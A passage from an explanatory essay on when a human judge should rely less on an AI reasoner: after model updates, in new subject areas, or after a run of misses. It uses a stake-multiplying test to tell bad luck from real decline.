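A judge should decide in advance what would reduce their reliance on a reasoner. Elga notes that what matters is how good an adviser is in the present circumstances, not in general. A weather forecaster may have all the right data but be too drunk to use it, and a friend with good judgement may be unable to think clearly in hot weather.

The most common change to an AI system is a new model version. Its developer may also replace its instructions or search tool without changing the system's name, and the new version may be better on average but worse at something the judge depends on. The judge can run both versions on the same open questions and investigate any large differences. Until some of those questions are settled, the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. If the company in the factory example lowered its estimated chance of transfer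 from 70% to 50% after an update, the 72.5% would fall to 57.5%.

A new subject calls for a similar reduction in reliance, even if the reasoner hasn't changed. Users can easily miss this because the answers look just as fluent and confident. The operator could have the system label each question by subject and show how many of its claims in that subject have been settled, even if none have.

A run of misses is harder to interpret, because with about 50 questions a season, luck can greatly change a good forecaster's rank. Preseen's AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and was about 40th partway through the summer one, but only two of the humans in the spring top ten were there again in summer.

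The judge can use the imaginary bets described earlier to tell bad luck from a real decline. To test whether the reasoner's 95% claims are true only 80% of the time, the judge starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 4 (20% ÷ 5%) after each miss and by 0.84 (80% ÷ 95%) after each success. If the stake reaches 20, the judge relies on the reasoner less. Three unrelated misses in the first nine claims would be enough, or four in the first eighteen.

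A long run of successes shrinks the stake so much that a later decline could go unnoticed, so the judge should restart from 1 at regular intervals, such as every 20 claims. Each restart adds a risk of a false alarm, so an alarm should first lead to smaller commitments and more trials. The judge should also review earlier decisions that still depend on the reasoner. For example, if the company has approved the factory but not started building, it can still stop.
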